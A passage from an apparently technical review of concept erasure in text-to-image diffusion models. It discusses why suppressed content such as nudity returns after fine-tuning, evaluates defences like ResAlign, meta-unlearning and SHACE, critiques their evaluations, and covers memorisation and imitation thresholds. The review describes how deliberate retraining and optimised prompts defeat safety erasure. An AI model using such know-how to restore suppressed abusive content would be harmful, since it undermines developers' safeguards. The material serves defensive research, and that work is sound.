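Aladawi and colleagues tested a defence meant to stop suppressed golf-ball content from returning. It worked better when they based it on things that look like golf balls, such as pearls and eggs, than when they based it on other sports balls. This fits the idea that shared visual features matter more than shared categories, though they made the comparison only for golf balls. In a related result for language models, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes recovery after harmless training to syntax.

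Shared features could help a model relearn a concept from almost no data, or reuse knowledge that erasure left in place. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) separates these possibilities with an experiment on image classifiers, which label pictures instead of generating them. The researchers made classifiers forget particular training pictures, which reduced accuracy on those pictures to around 50 percent. They then trained the classifiers further on only the remaining pictures, and accuracy on the forgotten ones rose to nearly 100 percent.

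Siddiqui and colleagues also trained a classifier from scratch without the forgotten pictures. Its accuracy on them stayed at 50 percent after the same further training. The remaining pictures therefore did not contain enough information to produce the recovery, most of which must have come from something the unlearning methods had left in the parameters. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* supports this by showing that the internal features of classifiers that had undergone unlearning still separated the forgotten material so well that a simple linear test recovered nearly the original accuracy.

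Making a classifier forget certain pictures is a different task from erasing a whole concept from an image generator, and the studies of Stable Diffusion include no equally clean comparison. The classifier results make it likely that accidental recovery mostly reuses old knowledge, but they do not establish how much of the recovery in a diffusion model comes from that knowledge.

### Edits that are easy to reverse

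Erasing a concept usually makes only a small change to a large model. The edited model's parameters can therefore remain close to values that would let it generate the concept well, and a little more training may be enough to bring the concept back.

Siddiqui and colleagues found that the distance between the original and edited parameters predicted how well a classifier resisted recovery, as did whether performance stayed good along the straight line between them. If it does, fine-tuning can move the parameters back along that line without making performance worse on the way. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* makes a similar argument about language models, that training can more easily reconnect a suppressed response to machinery that is still there than build something new.

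Observations of diffusion models fit this account. When Kim, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless pictures, suppressed content often returned early, before the model had learned the look of the new pictures. The return was only partial, and on average the fine-tuned models produced such content less often than the original model did. The researchers suggest that the parameters first move back towards their original state and then adapt to the new pictures.

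The size of the change cannot fully explain why content returns, because UCE makes a quick edit to one kind of layer and still resists accidental recovery better than most methods. Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect UCE resists recovery because it links an erased name directly to a general idea, such as "a celebrity". When they fine-tuned every parameter after a UCE edit, the erased celebrities still hardly returned. Pictures of other people don't show which face belongs to the erased name, so training on them is unlikely to restore the link between the name and the face.

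ESD's edit may be less specific. When a developer erases 100 names at once, much of the change could apply to names in general, and training on ten other celebrities could then undo that part for all 100. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why recovery after ESD became much stronger as the number of erased concepts grew. Suriyakumar and colleagues saw no such increase with the other six methods.

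### Do attention heads drift back?

A more specific explanation involves attention heads, the parallel units in each attention layer. Each head selects and combines different information from the picture or the prompt. Li and colleagues propose that some heads tend to return to their original behaviour during fine-tuning, which would likely undo any erasure stored in them.

They first fine-tuned unedited models on unrelated subjects and picked out the 30 heads whose outputs changed least. Then they fine-tuned models from which they had erased a concept, and compared each head's output with that of the same head in the original model. The 30 stable heads were closer to the original than other heads, whichever erasure method they used.

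This comparison leaves some doubt about whether the heads drifted back. The published chart shows the distances after fine-tuning, and a head that the erasure had barely changed would also appear close to the original without having moved back.

Li and colleagues also tested an erasure that left the 30 stable heads unchanged. With guns as the erased concept, 6 percent of prompts produced a gun after fine-tuning, compared with 34 percent when the erasure could change every head. But the figure was 4 percent when the erasure left 30 random heads unchanged instead, and also 4 percent when it left the 30 least stable heads unchanged, so the test doesn't strongly support their explanation.

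On harder prompts designed to get around the erasure, protecting the stable heads worked better than protecting random ones. Most of that advantage existed before fine-tuning began, so we can learn little about drift from it. The experiment is good evidence that the location of an edit affects how long it lasts, but much weaker evidence that stable heads in particular cause recovery.

### What a simple mathematical model shows

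Suriyakumar and colleagues go further and argue that some recovery is inevitable. They study a much simpler denoiser, a single matrix $W$ that estimates the noise by multiplying the noisy picture. It has no text encoder and receives no prompt. At a given noise level its loss is

$$L_t(W) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert W x_t - \epsilon \rVert^2$$

The noisy picture $x_t$ is the same mixture as before, with weight $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ on the clean picture and $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ on the noise. A direction, in this model, is a fixed pattern of changes to the numbers that make up a picture. The matrix $\Sigma$ records how much the new pictures vary along each direction. Adding noise turns it into $\Sigma_t = \bar\alpha_t \Sigma + (1-\bar\alpha_t) I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The gradient of the loss is then

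$$\nabla L_t = 2\left(W\Sigma_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; I\right)$$

The paper represents an erased concept as a set of directions and calls the erasure successful if $W$ is zero there. It proves a lower limit on the gradient in those directions. The limit grows with the overlap between the erased directions and the directions in which fine-tuning pushes the model. The researchers conclude that any overlap causes the concept to partly return.

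But the gradient does not depend on the overlap. If $W$ is zero in the erased directions, the term $W\Sigma_t$ vanishes there, and the gradient along each of them is $-2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. This value does not contain $\Sigma$, so the push is equally strong whether the new pictures show the erased concept or have nothing in common with it. A lemma in the paper's appendix derives the same value without using the overlap. The paper's overlap measure is also a minimum, so it falls to zero when even one fine-tuning direction is at right angles to all the erased ones. The lower limit is then zero too, even though the actual gradient is not.

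The training program adds noise in every direction, including the erased ones. A denoiser that ignores the erased directions makes errors there regardless of what the pictures contain, and training corrects those errors by giving $W$ some weight in those directions again.

Whether the concept comes back with that weight is a separate question. Consider a single erased direction at a noise level where $\bar\alpha_t = 0.5$, so that both the picture and the noise have a weight of about 0.71. Suppose the original pictures varied along this direction with a variance of 1. Setting the gradient to zero gives the best original value of $W$ there:

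$$W = \frac{0.71}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5} = 0.71$$

With this value, the denoiser treats half of what it finds along the direction as noise and keeps the other half as part of the picture. Erasure then sets $W$ to zero. If the new pictures don't vary along this direction at all, the gradient is −1.41, and training raises the weight until it reaches

$$W = \frac{0.71}{0.5 \times 0 + 0.5} = 1.41$$

The weight is now 1.41, twice its original value, but the finished picture still contains nothing along the erased direction. Everything along that direction in the new noisy pictures is noise, and the weight removes all of it. If the new pictures had varied along that direction as much as the original ones, the weight would have returned to 0.71 and the old variation would have returned too.

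So in this model, overlap affects the final result but not the initial push. However, a fine-tuning run that stopped early, when the weight reached 0.71 on its way from 0 to 1.41, would restore the original behaviour even without overlap.

The example also shows that defining erasure as a weight of zero does not fit ESD or UCE. A denoiser with no weight along a direction leaves all the random noise there, but models edited with these methods still produce clean pictures of something else.

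The model shows that training can change a denoiser in ways the new training images do not require. It does not prove that an erased concept will reappear in generated images. Because the model has no prompt, it also cannot distinguish between erasure methods that work through the prompt. This is a serious limitation, since UCE and ESD behave so differently in the experiments. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to nonlinear models, which include every image generator discussed here.

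### Retraining on the erased concept

In accidental recovery, the product $g_{\text{new}} \cdot g_c$ may be large, small or negative, depending on what the new pictures share with the erased concept. In deliberate retraining, the new pictures show the concept itself, so the two gradients are the same and the product becomes $g_c \cdot g_c$. This is a sum of squares, so it is positive unless the gradient is zero, and each small step trains the model towards the behaviour that the developer suppressed.

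Deliberate recovery is harder to prevent than accidental recovery. An erasure method can withstand accidental recovery by keeping the erasure away from the parameters that ordinary fine-tuning tends to change, but this doesn't help when someone trains the model specifically to undo the erasure. Blocking every change that could restore the concept would also tend to block changes needed for legitimate fine-tuning, because neighbouring concepts share so many features.

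Retraining also needs much less data than the original training. After erasure, the model still knows what it learned about light, materials, faces and the meaning of captions, and it often retains much of the suppressed concept too. Further training only has to supply what is missing or restore a broken connection. Personalisation shows that a small set of pictures can teach a model a subject it has never seen.

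Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like other existing parameter-level erasure methods, offers no general guarantee against explicit relearning. They expect the outcome to depend on the data, the training objective and how long training lasts.

A company that sells fine-tuning for a hosted model can inspect customers' pictures and refuse jobs plainly meant to restore abusive content. Kim, Choi and colleagues point out that this check does not prevent accidental recovery, because the pictures involved are harmless, so the company also needs to retest the model after fine-tuning. With an open-weight model, whoever does the fine-tuning decides whether to run either check.

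## Can suppression be made to survive fine-tuning?

The developer of an open-weight model usually can't retest it after other people fine-tune it, so any protection for the erasure has to be built into the parameters before release. Researchers have tried simulating later fine-tuning during erasure, keeping the erasure out of the parts of the model that fine-tuning tends to restore, and removing the harmful part of training updates. Some of these defences greatly reduce accidental recovery of the erased content, but deliberate retraining still restores it.

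### Rehearsing later fine-tuning

Ordinary erasure improves only the model that the developer is about to release. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, introduced ResAlign, which also considers what that model would become after someone fine-tuned it. ResAlign makes this quantity small:

$$L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) + \alpha R(\theta) + \beta\,[\,L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{FT}) - L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\,]$$

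Here $\theta$ are the parameters to be released and $\theta_{FT}$ are the parameters after a simulated fine-tuning run. $L_{\text{harm}}$ is the ordinary denoising error on sexual pictures with its sign reversed, so it falls as the model gets worse at denoising them. $R$ grows as the model drifts from the original on harmless prompts. The bracket measures how much harmful ability the simulated run restores, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the terms.

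To shrink the bracket, the program needs to know how a small change in $\theta$ would alter $\theta_{FT}$. Tracing that through every step of the simulated run would take far too much memory. ResAlign instead treats the fine-tuned model as a compromise between fitting the new pictures and staying close to the starting point:

$$\theta_{FT} = \arg\min_{\theta'} \; L_{FT}(\theta') + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\lVert \theta' - \theta \rVert^2$$

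$L_{FT}$ is the error on the new pictures, and $\gamma$ sets how far the parameters may move. Suppose a model has one parameter, $\gamma = 1$, and the error is $\tfrac{1}{2}h(\theta' - a)^2$, where $a$ is the value that minimises the error and $h$ is how steeply the error rises away from $a$. The compromise is then $\theta_{FT} = (\theta + ha)/(1+h)$. If $h = 4$ and the developer moves $\theta$ by 1, the fine-tuned value moves by only 0.2, because training pulls it back towards $a$. If $h = 0$, the whole change survives. The calculation therefore favours changes that training on the new pictures would not undo.

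A model trained to withstand one kind of fine-tuning may not withstand others, so ResAlign varies the pictures and the form of training across the fine-tuning runs it simulates. Most of the reduction in sexual content came from this variation. Without any simulated runs, 22.7 percent of test pictures contained sexual content after harmless fine-tuning. Simulating a single kind of fine-tuning reduced that to 18.3 percent, varying the pictures reduced it to 3.2 percent, and varying the form of training as well reduced it to 1.9 percent.

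The table compares ResAlign with three other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using two sets of harmless pictures. AdvUnlearn trains the erasure against prompts chosen to get around it, and SafeGen is another method for suppressing sexual content. Each figure is the share of generated pictures in which a detector found sexual content.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After the first set | After the second set |
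|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.0% | not tested | not tested |
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% |
| SafeGen | 12.0% | 31.5% | 33.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% |

Every method did worse on the second set. People had made those pictures with Stable Diffusion itself, so training on them may have pulled the edited models back towards the original. ResAlign made ordinary pictures only slightly worse, raising FID from 16.90 to 18.18.

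Part of ResAlign's lead comes from harsher erasure, which runs training in reverse on sexual pictures and can make related prompts produce distorted, mosaic-like images. When Li, Gu and colleagues combined the rehearsal with ESD's gentler objective, the rate was 6.1 percent before fine-tuning and 8.2 and 11.8 percent after it. These rates are still better than those of ESD alone, but this test used low-rank adapters, while the main one changed every parameter.

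Li, Gu and colleagues also explain ResAlign's effect theoretically, arguing that it moves the model into a flat region where small parameter changes have little effect. Their derivation treats fine-tuning as a small random change with no preferred direction, so the product $g_{\text{new}} \cdot g_c$, which describes how training on new pictures initially affects the erased concept, averages to zero. Real fine-tuning has a direction, so flatness is probably only part of the explanation.

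Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, simulate deliberate retraining instead. They add an objective to an existing erasure method. This objective shrinks the gradient of the error on the erased concept, so each retraining step achieves less. It also makes that gradient oppose the gradients of related harmless concepts, so a step that improves the model's pictures of nudity worsens its pictures of women, for example. They call this self-destruction, because anyone who restores the concept should end up with a damaged model.

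In the researchers' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, meta-unlearning slowed deliberate retraining but did not stop it. Retraining raised the share of nude pictures from 6 percent to as much as 54 percent with one version of ESD alone, and from 0 to as much as 38 percent with meta-unlearning added. The defence worked much better against harmless fine-tuning, which left the share at 15 percent with ESD alone and 4 percent with meta-unlearning added.

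The self-destruction that retraining triggers also seems to partly reverse as retraining continues. Gao and colleagues asked a model for a picture of a woman at successive points during retraining. The first image had no human features. Later ones looked increasingly like women, though their quality stayed fairly low.

### Keeping the erasure out of stable attention heads

Li, Xiong and colleagues built a defence on their idea that some attention heads drift back to their original behaviour during fine-tuning. Their method, Stable-Head-Aware Concept Erasure (SHACE), trains the model towards a target like ESD's, but sets the gradient to zero for the 30 heads that changed least when the researchers fine-tuned unedited models. Training can therefore erase the concept only by changing the other trainable parameters.

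The main test, the one with guns and a dog, used Stable Diffusion 1.5. The fine-tuning used DreamBooth, a common personalisation method, and four pictures of the dog. The table shows the share of gun prompts that produced a gun. The last column is for prompts optimised to get around the erasure.

| Method | Before | After | Optimised prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.20 → 0.51 |
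| UCE | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.36 → 0.48 |
| ResAlign | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.36 → 0.56 |
| SHACE | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.10 → 0.16 |
| SHACE without protected heads | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.04 → 0.44 |

Nearly all the rates in this test are multiples of 0.02, which suggests that it used about 50 prompts. If so, ResAlign and SHACE differ by a single picture on the ordinary prompts after fine-tuning, and ResAlign's rate rose less than SHACE's. SHACE has a much clearer advantage on the optimised prompts.

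The last row shows how much the protection matters, although random heads worked about as well as stable ones on ordinary prompts. The protection also helps other methods. Adding it to ESD, for example, lowered the rate after fine-tuning from 0.24 to 0.10.

SHACE's suppression survived changes to the test. The researchers replaced the dog with a person or a vase, used two forms of fine-tuning that had not been used to choose the heads, and trained for up to three times as long. The rate never exceeded 0.08. For adult nudity, SHACE's rate rose from 0.02 to 0.06 after the dog training, while ESD's rose from 0.44 to 0.50.

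### Projecting updates

Projected gradient unlearning, which Aladawi and colleagues adapted from image classifiers, starts from a model that has already undergone erasure. The developer gives it prompts for harmless things that look like the erased concept, such as pearls and eggs for a golf ball. The program records the signals entering each layer and finds the main directions in which they vary. It then runs an extra round of training, for ESD models with the erasure objective, and removes the part of each update that lies along those directions:

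$$g' = g - gP$$

Here $g$ is the gradient for one layer and $P$ is a matrix that picks out the chosen directions. Suppose a layer has two inputs, and pearls and eggs use only the first. An update of (3, 4) then becomes (0, 4), and the layer responds to pearls and eggs exactly as before.

Aladawi and colleagues say this guarantees that later fine-tuning cannot undo the erasure, but their published algorithm doesn't support the claim. It applies the projection only to the developer's extra round of training, where it protects concepts like pearls and eggs. Someone who later fine-tunes the released model makes ordinary updates, including the part that the projection removed from the developer's updates, so the projection doesn't prevent them from undoing the erasure.

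Their results fit this reading. Golf balls still came back after ESD with the extra round, but later, and the peak rate fell from 75 to 40 percent. For Van Gogh's style, the peak fell from 71.4 to 28.6 percent, which the researchers count as no revival because it is below their 30 percent threshold. That result comes from the best of four settings, and the style returned in two of the others.

Meta-unlearning had the opposite strengths in the same tests, with peaks of 22.5 percent for golf balls and 35.2 percent for Van Gogh. Aladawi and colleagues suggest that projection suits styles, which involve many layers, while rehearsal suits objects, which the model stores more compactly. That may be right, but they tested only one style and one object. Their method took about 6 minutes, compared with about 2 hours for meta-unlearning.

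### Who has to cooperate

ResAlign, meta-unlearning, SHACE and the published form of projected gradient unlearning need only the developer's cooperation. A retailer who fine-tunes the released model on product photographs gets the protection without knowing about it, so these methods are useful against accidental recovery of suppressed content.

Applying a projection to every later update could give firmer protection, but only if whoever runs the training includes it. A company that sells fine-tuning for a hosted model could impose it on all its customers, and a careful business could adopt it voluntarily, but an attacker with a downloaded copy would leave it out. Li, Xiong and colleagues suggest that lasting erasure may require safety constraints throughout later training, which an attacker could also leave out.

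The developer-side defences cannot stop a hostile person either, though they may make harmful fine-tuning harder. SHACE offers no general guarantee against deliberate relearning. Li, Gu and colleagues consider perfect resilience to harmful data very difficult, if not impossible, because someone can teach the model the erased concept as a new subject, and diffusion models learn new subjects easily. Casper and colleagues conclude similarly that, for open-weight models in general, developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning burdensome enough.

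ResAlign's main version trains on pictures of the unwanted content, while meta-unlearning and SHACE use the original model to generate such pictures. In most countries, a developer could not lawfully do either with CSAM. The developer could use a proxy such as adult nudity instead, but would then have to assume that the protection extends to CSAM, which the published tests of these methods do not show.

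### What a fair test needs

Defences usually do best in their developers' own tests. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that their defences resist thousands of harmful training examples, but when outsiders test the best methods, they last only around several hundred training steps. Most of that evidence concerns language models. *One Step to the Side* (2026) surveys 15 recent defences against malicious fine-tuning and finds that researchers had mostly tested them against fixed attacks that took no account of the defence.

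A test also has to cover more than one concept and form of training, because a method can do poorly in one case and well in another. In the ResAlign table, harmless fine-tuning brought AdvUnlearn's rate of sexual content close to the original model's. But in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, AdvUnlearn still kept Van Gogh's style out of 72.5 percent of pictures after deliberate retraining with an adapter, while five other methods managed at most 18.5 percent.

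Testing on unseen forms of fine-tuning is particularly informative for defences that rely on rehearsal. In the gun experiment, ResAlign's rate rose from 0.04 to 0.12 and 0.14 under the two forms not used to choose SHACE's heads. Both rates were higher than its 0.08 after DreamBooth, though they are rough because there were few prompts.

Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, propose a common benchmark for harmless fine-tuning. It scores a model's safety, prompt-following, picture quality and robustness, then combines the four in a harmonic mean, so a low score on any one sharply lowers the result. The tests include fine-tuning for specialised subjects and for other languages. For most of the stronger methods, erasure survived fine-tuning with adapters better than fine-tuning of every parameter.

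However, the robustness score is very sensitive to small changes. It is $1/(1+e^{\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the rise in harmful output after fine-tuning. As the formulas are written, with harmful output in percent, a model that doesn't change scores 0.5 and one whose harmful output rises by 5 percentage points scores 0.007. If the other three scores are 0.9, that difference lowers the overall score from 0.75 to 0.03. Alam and colleagues advise reading the overall score as a ranking, but developers should also see the raw change.

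Automatic detectors add their own errors. Alam and colleagues compared their detector with human judgements on 250 pictures and found that it wrongly flagged 10 percent of the safe ones and missed 11 percent of the unsafe ones. With errors of that size, a difference of a few percentage points is hard to trust unless people also look at the pictures.

The main tests of these defences compare erasure methods with one another, but they should also include a model that never learned the concept, as Siddiqui and colleagues did with classifiers. If restoring an erased concept takes as much data and computing as teaching it to such a model, erasure has worked about as well as full removal could. If it takes far less, the released model has kept something that makes the concept easier to relearn. Training a large image model twice is expensive, but a small model and a harmless proxy concept would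 be enough for a first comparison.

Even a good result on that comparison would not show that retraining is hard in practice. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that nobody knows how big an obstacle it is to find the training data. Tests should therefore report all the time, money and effort that retraining takes, including what it takes to get the data.

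### Newer image models

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.x and 2.x, whose denoiser is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the picture grid in stages and then enlarges it. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use transformers, the design used in most language models, and predict a velocity instead of the noise.

Alam and colleagues found the same kinds of failure in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and in SDXL, a larger U-Net model, after harmless fine-tuning. *Concept Score Relearning* (2026) reports that deliberate retraining can recover erased concepts in both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1-dev.

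There is much less evidence that the defences carry over to other models. ResAlign did well on SDXL, where the rate of sexual content rose from 3.3 percent to 4.4 percent after fine-tuning on one harmless dataset and to 5.9 percent on the other. Gao and colleagues show sample pictures for SDXL but no scores. The newest model in the SHACE tests is Stable Diffusion 2.0, and Aladawi and colleagues used only version 1.4. None of these results involves a transformer.

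Even basic erasure needs some adaptation to work on FLUX. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) leaves ESD out of its FLUX experiments because ESD works on noise estimates, whereas FLUX predicts velocities. This looks solvable, since the difference between two velocity predictions can be reversed in the same way as the difference between two noise estimates. UCE erased most of the tested objects from FLUX, but churches and gas pumps partly remained. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) combines several single-concept erasures for FLUX in one low-rank adapter. A developer would have to merge that adapter into the model before release, because users could otherwise leave it out.

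SHACE would need more rethinking to work on FLUX. It protects heads in the U-Net's cross-attention layers, but FLUX processes words and picture regions together and has no separate cross-attention layers. Adapting SHACE would at least require repeating the search for stable heads, as each version of Stable Diffusion already does.

ResAlign's formulas do not depend on the network's design, so the main obstacle to using it on larger models is the compute and memory it needs. Training on Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose denoiser has fewer than a billion parameters, took about an hour and up to 56 gigabytes of memory. FLUX.1 has about 12 billion parameters. A developer who has to simplify the rehearsal of fine-tuning for a model of that size should probably keep the variety of pictures, which accounted for most of the improvement on the smaller model.

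## Does a model depend on particular training pictures?

Concept erasure and the defences built around it start from a model that has already learned the unwanted concept. Developers can also try to keep a model from learning it by removing pictures from the training data. How much this achieves depends on how much each picture affects the model. A model trained on enough pictures mostly learns what many of them have in common, so removing any one of them usually changes very little. If the model worked by copying instead, removing a picture would also remove whatever the model could make from it.

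### The average clean picture

Many different clean pictures could turn into the same noisy one. Suppose that $y$ is a clean picture $x$ plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, added without fading the picture first. The estimate of $x$ with the smallest average squared error is then $\mathbb{E}[x \mid y]$, the average of all the clean pictures that could lie behind $y$, with likelier ones counting for more. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, relate this average to the score, the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more probable most quickly:

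$$\nabla \log p_\sigma(y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x \mid y] - y}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $p_\sigma(y)$ is the probability density of the noisy picture, and the left side is the score. The right side points from the noisy picture towards the average clean one. A denoiser that estimates this average therefore also gives the direction of more probable pictures. The program makes a picture by moving in that direction in small steps. Estimating the noise is equivalent, because the noise estimate is $y$ minus the average, divided by $\sigma$.

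When noise hides nearly everything, thousands of faces could lie behind it. Their average is a blurred face to which no single picture contributes much. As the noise falls, fewer pictures fit. For a finite training set $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the average has an exact form, which Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, call the optimal denoiser:

$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid y] = \sum_i w_i\, x_i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert y - x_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

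The weights $w_i$ add up to 1, and training pictures closer to $y$ get more weight. For example, suppose the training set has two "pictures" that are single numbers, 0 and 1, and the noisy value is $y = 0.6$. With $\sigma = 1$, the weights are about 0.475 for the picture at 0 and 0.525 for the picture at 1, so both contribute to the average, which is about 0.525. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the picture at 1 gets more than 99.99 percent of the weight, and the average is practically a copy of it.

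A program that used this formula all the way down to zero noise could only reproduce its training pictures. Copying is therefore the best possible solution to the training problem, measured on the training set alone. Networks don't reach this solution, so they are not limited to copying.

According to Niedoba and colleagues, the most accurate formulas for a trained denoiser's output compare patches instead of whole pictures. Such a formula takes the training pictures that match one region of the noisy picture, averages them in that region, and does the same for the other regions. The eyebrows can then come from one group of pictures and the chin from another, producing a face that appears in neither group. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) describes a related process, in which diffusion models create new data by combining small learned features into larger ones.

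The training procedure may be part of the reason. The network's target is one particular clean picture at a time, not the average, so the target varies between draws even when the noisy input is nearly the same. *Generalization Through Variance* (Vastola, 2025) shows that this variation is greatest at low noise and in the regions between training pictures. In simplified mathematical models, the result is a generator whose output resembles the training set with the gaps filled in. The theory covers models without captions and explains only part of the effect.

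### Two models with no picture in common

The most direct test is to train two models on entirely different pictures of the same kind. Kadkhodaie and colleagues did this with photographs of celebrities' faces, using sets of 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 pictures.

Researchers first compared how well a denoiser cleaned up its training pictures and new ones. When trained on 1 or 10 pictures, it did very well on those and badly on new ones. When trained on 100,000, its errors on training pictures and new ones matched at every noise level, so it did no better on pictures it had trained on.

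Then they removed duplicates, trained pairs of models on non-overlapping sets of pictures, and had both models in each pair generate images from the same noise. With up to 100 pictures each, the models produced near-copies of their own training pictures, so the two outputs differed. With 1,000, each output resembled a training picture but was distorted in places. With 100,000, the two models produced nearly identical faces that no longer resembled any picture in either training set.

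This result is strong evidence that the models didn't depend on particular pictures, because the two training sets had no pictures in common. It doesn't show that the models learned the true distribution of faces, since both could make the same mistakes. The figure of 100,000 comes from small pictures of one subject and a fairly small network, so it can't be assumed to hold for a general image model.

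Many programs add a little fresh noise after each denoising step, and Kadkhodaie and colleagues gave both models the same fresh noise as well as the same starting noise. Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026), in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, reran those models and varied the two kinds of noise separately. They compared the resulting pictures by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two pictures with the same pattern and 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity was 0.91 when the fresh noise was the same and 0.02 when it was different. With the same fresh noise, using the same starting noise as well made little difference.

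This changes the description of the experiment more than its conclusion. The noise determines which face appears, and both models have learned much the same way of turning noise into faces. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) also got similar faces from models trained on separate sets of 30,000 pictures, using a method that adds no fresh noise. But Emmerling and colleagues found strong agreement between two models trained on only 500 butterfly pictures each, so agreement alone is a weak sign that a model has stopped copying. Researchers also need to check, as Kadkhodaie and colleagues did, that the new pictures differ from the training pictures.

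### Fine detail depends more on the data

Two models trained on separate sets of pictures can match in the shape of a face but differ in the texture of its skin. Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, repeated the experiment with separate sets of 100,000 faces, but gave the models real pictures with varying amounts of noise. At high noise, both models changed the picture in nearly the same direction. At the lowest level, where the noise is almost invisible, the cosine similarity between their directions was only 0.55. The finished pictures still looked alike.

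Another test for stored pictures was to add a little noise to a face, denoise it, and then do both again. A model trained on 10 pictures apparently turned new faces into one of those 10, and the second round led back to the same one. The model trained on 100,000 pictures did not do this. So the differences in detail between models trained on large sets don't seem to come from training pictures stored whole.

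Wang and colleagues offer an explanation based on the simplest useful denoiser, which multiplies the noisy picture by a matrix and adds a constant. Such a denoiser can learn only two things from a dataset: the average picture, and how much the pictures vary along each direction. If pictures vary along a direction with variance $\lambda$, the denoiser keeps this fraction of what it finds there:

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \sigma^2}$$

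The denoiser treats the rest as noise. Two large random samples of faces have almost the same average and variances, so they produce almost the same denoiser. The pictures it makes look a lot like those from real networks trained on the same faces.

With limited data, the denoiser behaves on average as if the noise were stronger than it is. Suppose the true noise variance $\sigma^2$ is 0.01 and the effective value is 0.03. The fraction the denoiser keeps falls only from 0.99 to 0.97 along a direction with variance 1, such as the lighting across a whole face, but from 0.5 to 0.25 along a direction with variance 0.01, such as a fine texture. Fine detail therefore takes the most pictures to learn, which fits what Pavlova and Wei saw at low noise.

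Wang and colleagues also deliberately split a dataset into halves with different averages or variances, and the models trained on those halves agreed much less. This supports their explanation, but it can't be the whole explanation. Pictures closer to the simple denoiser's prediction were only slightly more consistent between models, with a correlation of 0.24, and real networks learn much besides averages and variances. I think a developer who filters data can still conclude that a large model changes when the statistics of its training set change, and that deleting a few pictures hardly changes those statistics.

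### Pictures that a model does copy

Some training pictures influence a model much more than others. In a summary of earlier studies, Vastola notes that diffusion models memorise more when the training set is small, contains duplicates or consists of simple pictures. The pictures most likely to be memorised are those with many copies in the training set and those unlike all the rest.

Both risks make sense in terms of the weighted average. A picture that occurs 100 times in the dataset counts 100 times in both the average and the training error, so the network can reduce its error a lot by reproducing that picture exactly. An unusual picture has no close neighbours, so when a noisy picture resembles it, the average includes little else.

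Captions can create the same situation inside an enormous dataset. With a caption $c$, the denoiser should estimate $\mathbb{E}[x \mid y, c]$, the average over pictures that fit both the noise and the caption. A vast number of pictures fit "a woman in a garden", but a caption with a rare name may fit only twenty, and those twenty then mostly determine what the name produces, even if the dataset contains billions of others. Real networks also learn from similar captions, so the effect is weaker than the formula implies. But *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) lists text prompts, and the exaggeration of their effect at generation time, among the factors that earlier researchers have linked to memorisation.

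A picture can therefore have almost no effect on a model's general ability and still strongly affect its output for one prompt. This matters most for people with only a few pictures online, because a model may have learned their likeness from a handful of files.

### How many pictures it takes to imitate a face or a style

A model can copy a training picture or imitate what it shows. Copying a portrait means reproducing it from memory, while imitating the person means drawing a recognisable face in poses and settings that no training picture contained. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many training pictures imitation requires in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*

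The ideal experiment would train a series of models, each on more pictures of the same person than the last. The researchers estimated that this would cost about $10 million for a single person or style with 100,000 available pictures. Instead, they used existing versions of Stable Diffusion, whose training data anyone could examine, and compared people who appear in that data rarely with people who appear often. They did the same for artists' styles.

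For each of 400 names in a group, the researchers estimated how many training pictures showed the person or style. They checked the pictures with a classifier because, on average, only 60 percent of those with a name in the caption showed what it named, so counting captions would have overestimated the number. They then generated 1,000 pictures per name and measured their similarity to the training pictures. Finally, they ordered the names by frequency and used a statistical method to find the point at which similarity jumps.

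The table shows these points, as numbers of training pictures.

| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical art styles | Modern art styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

Verma and colleagues give the threshold as 200 to 600 pictures, although three of their estimates for art styles are lower. People who rated the generated faces agreed with the threshold for 82.5 percent of the celebrities tested, and an art expert agreed for 95 percent of the styles.

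To imitate a person, a model needs roughly a few hundred pictures of them among the more than two billion in the dataset. The number depends on what the pictures are like. Politicians probably have a lower threshold than celebrities because about twice as many of their pictures show them alone. One celebrity had 706 pictures in the dataset but was alone in only 6 of them, and the model imitated her poorly.

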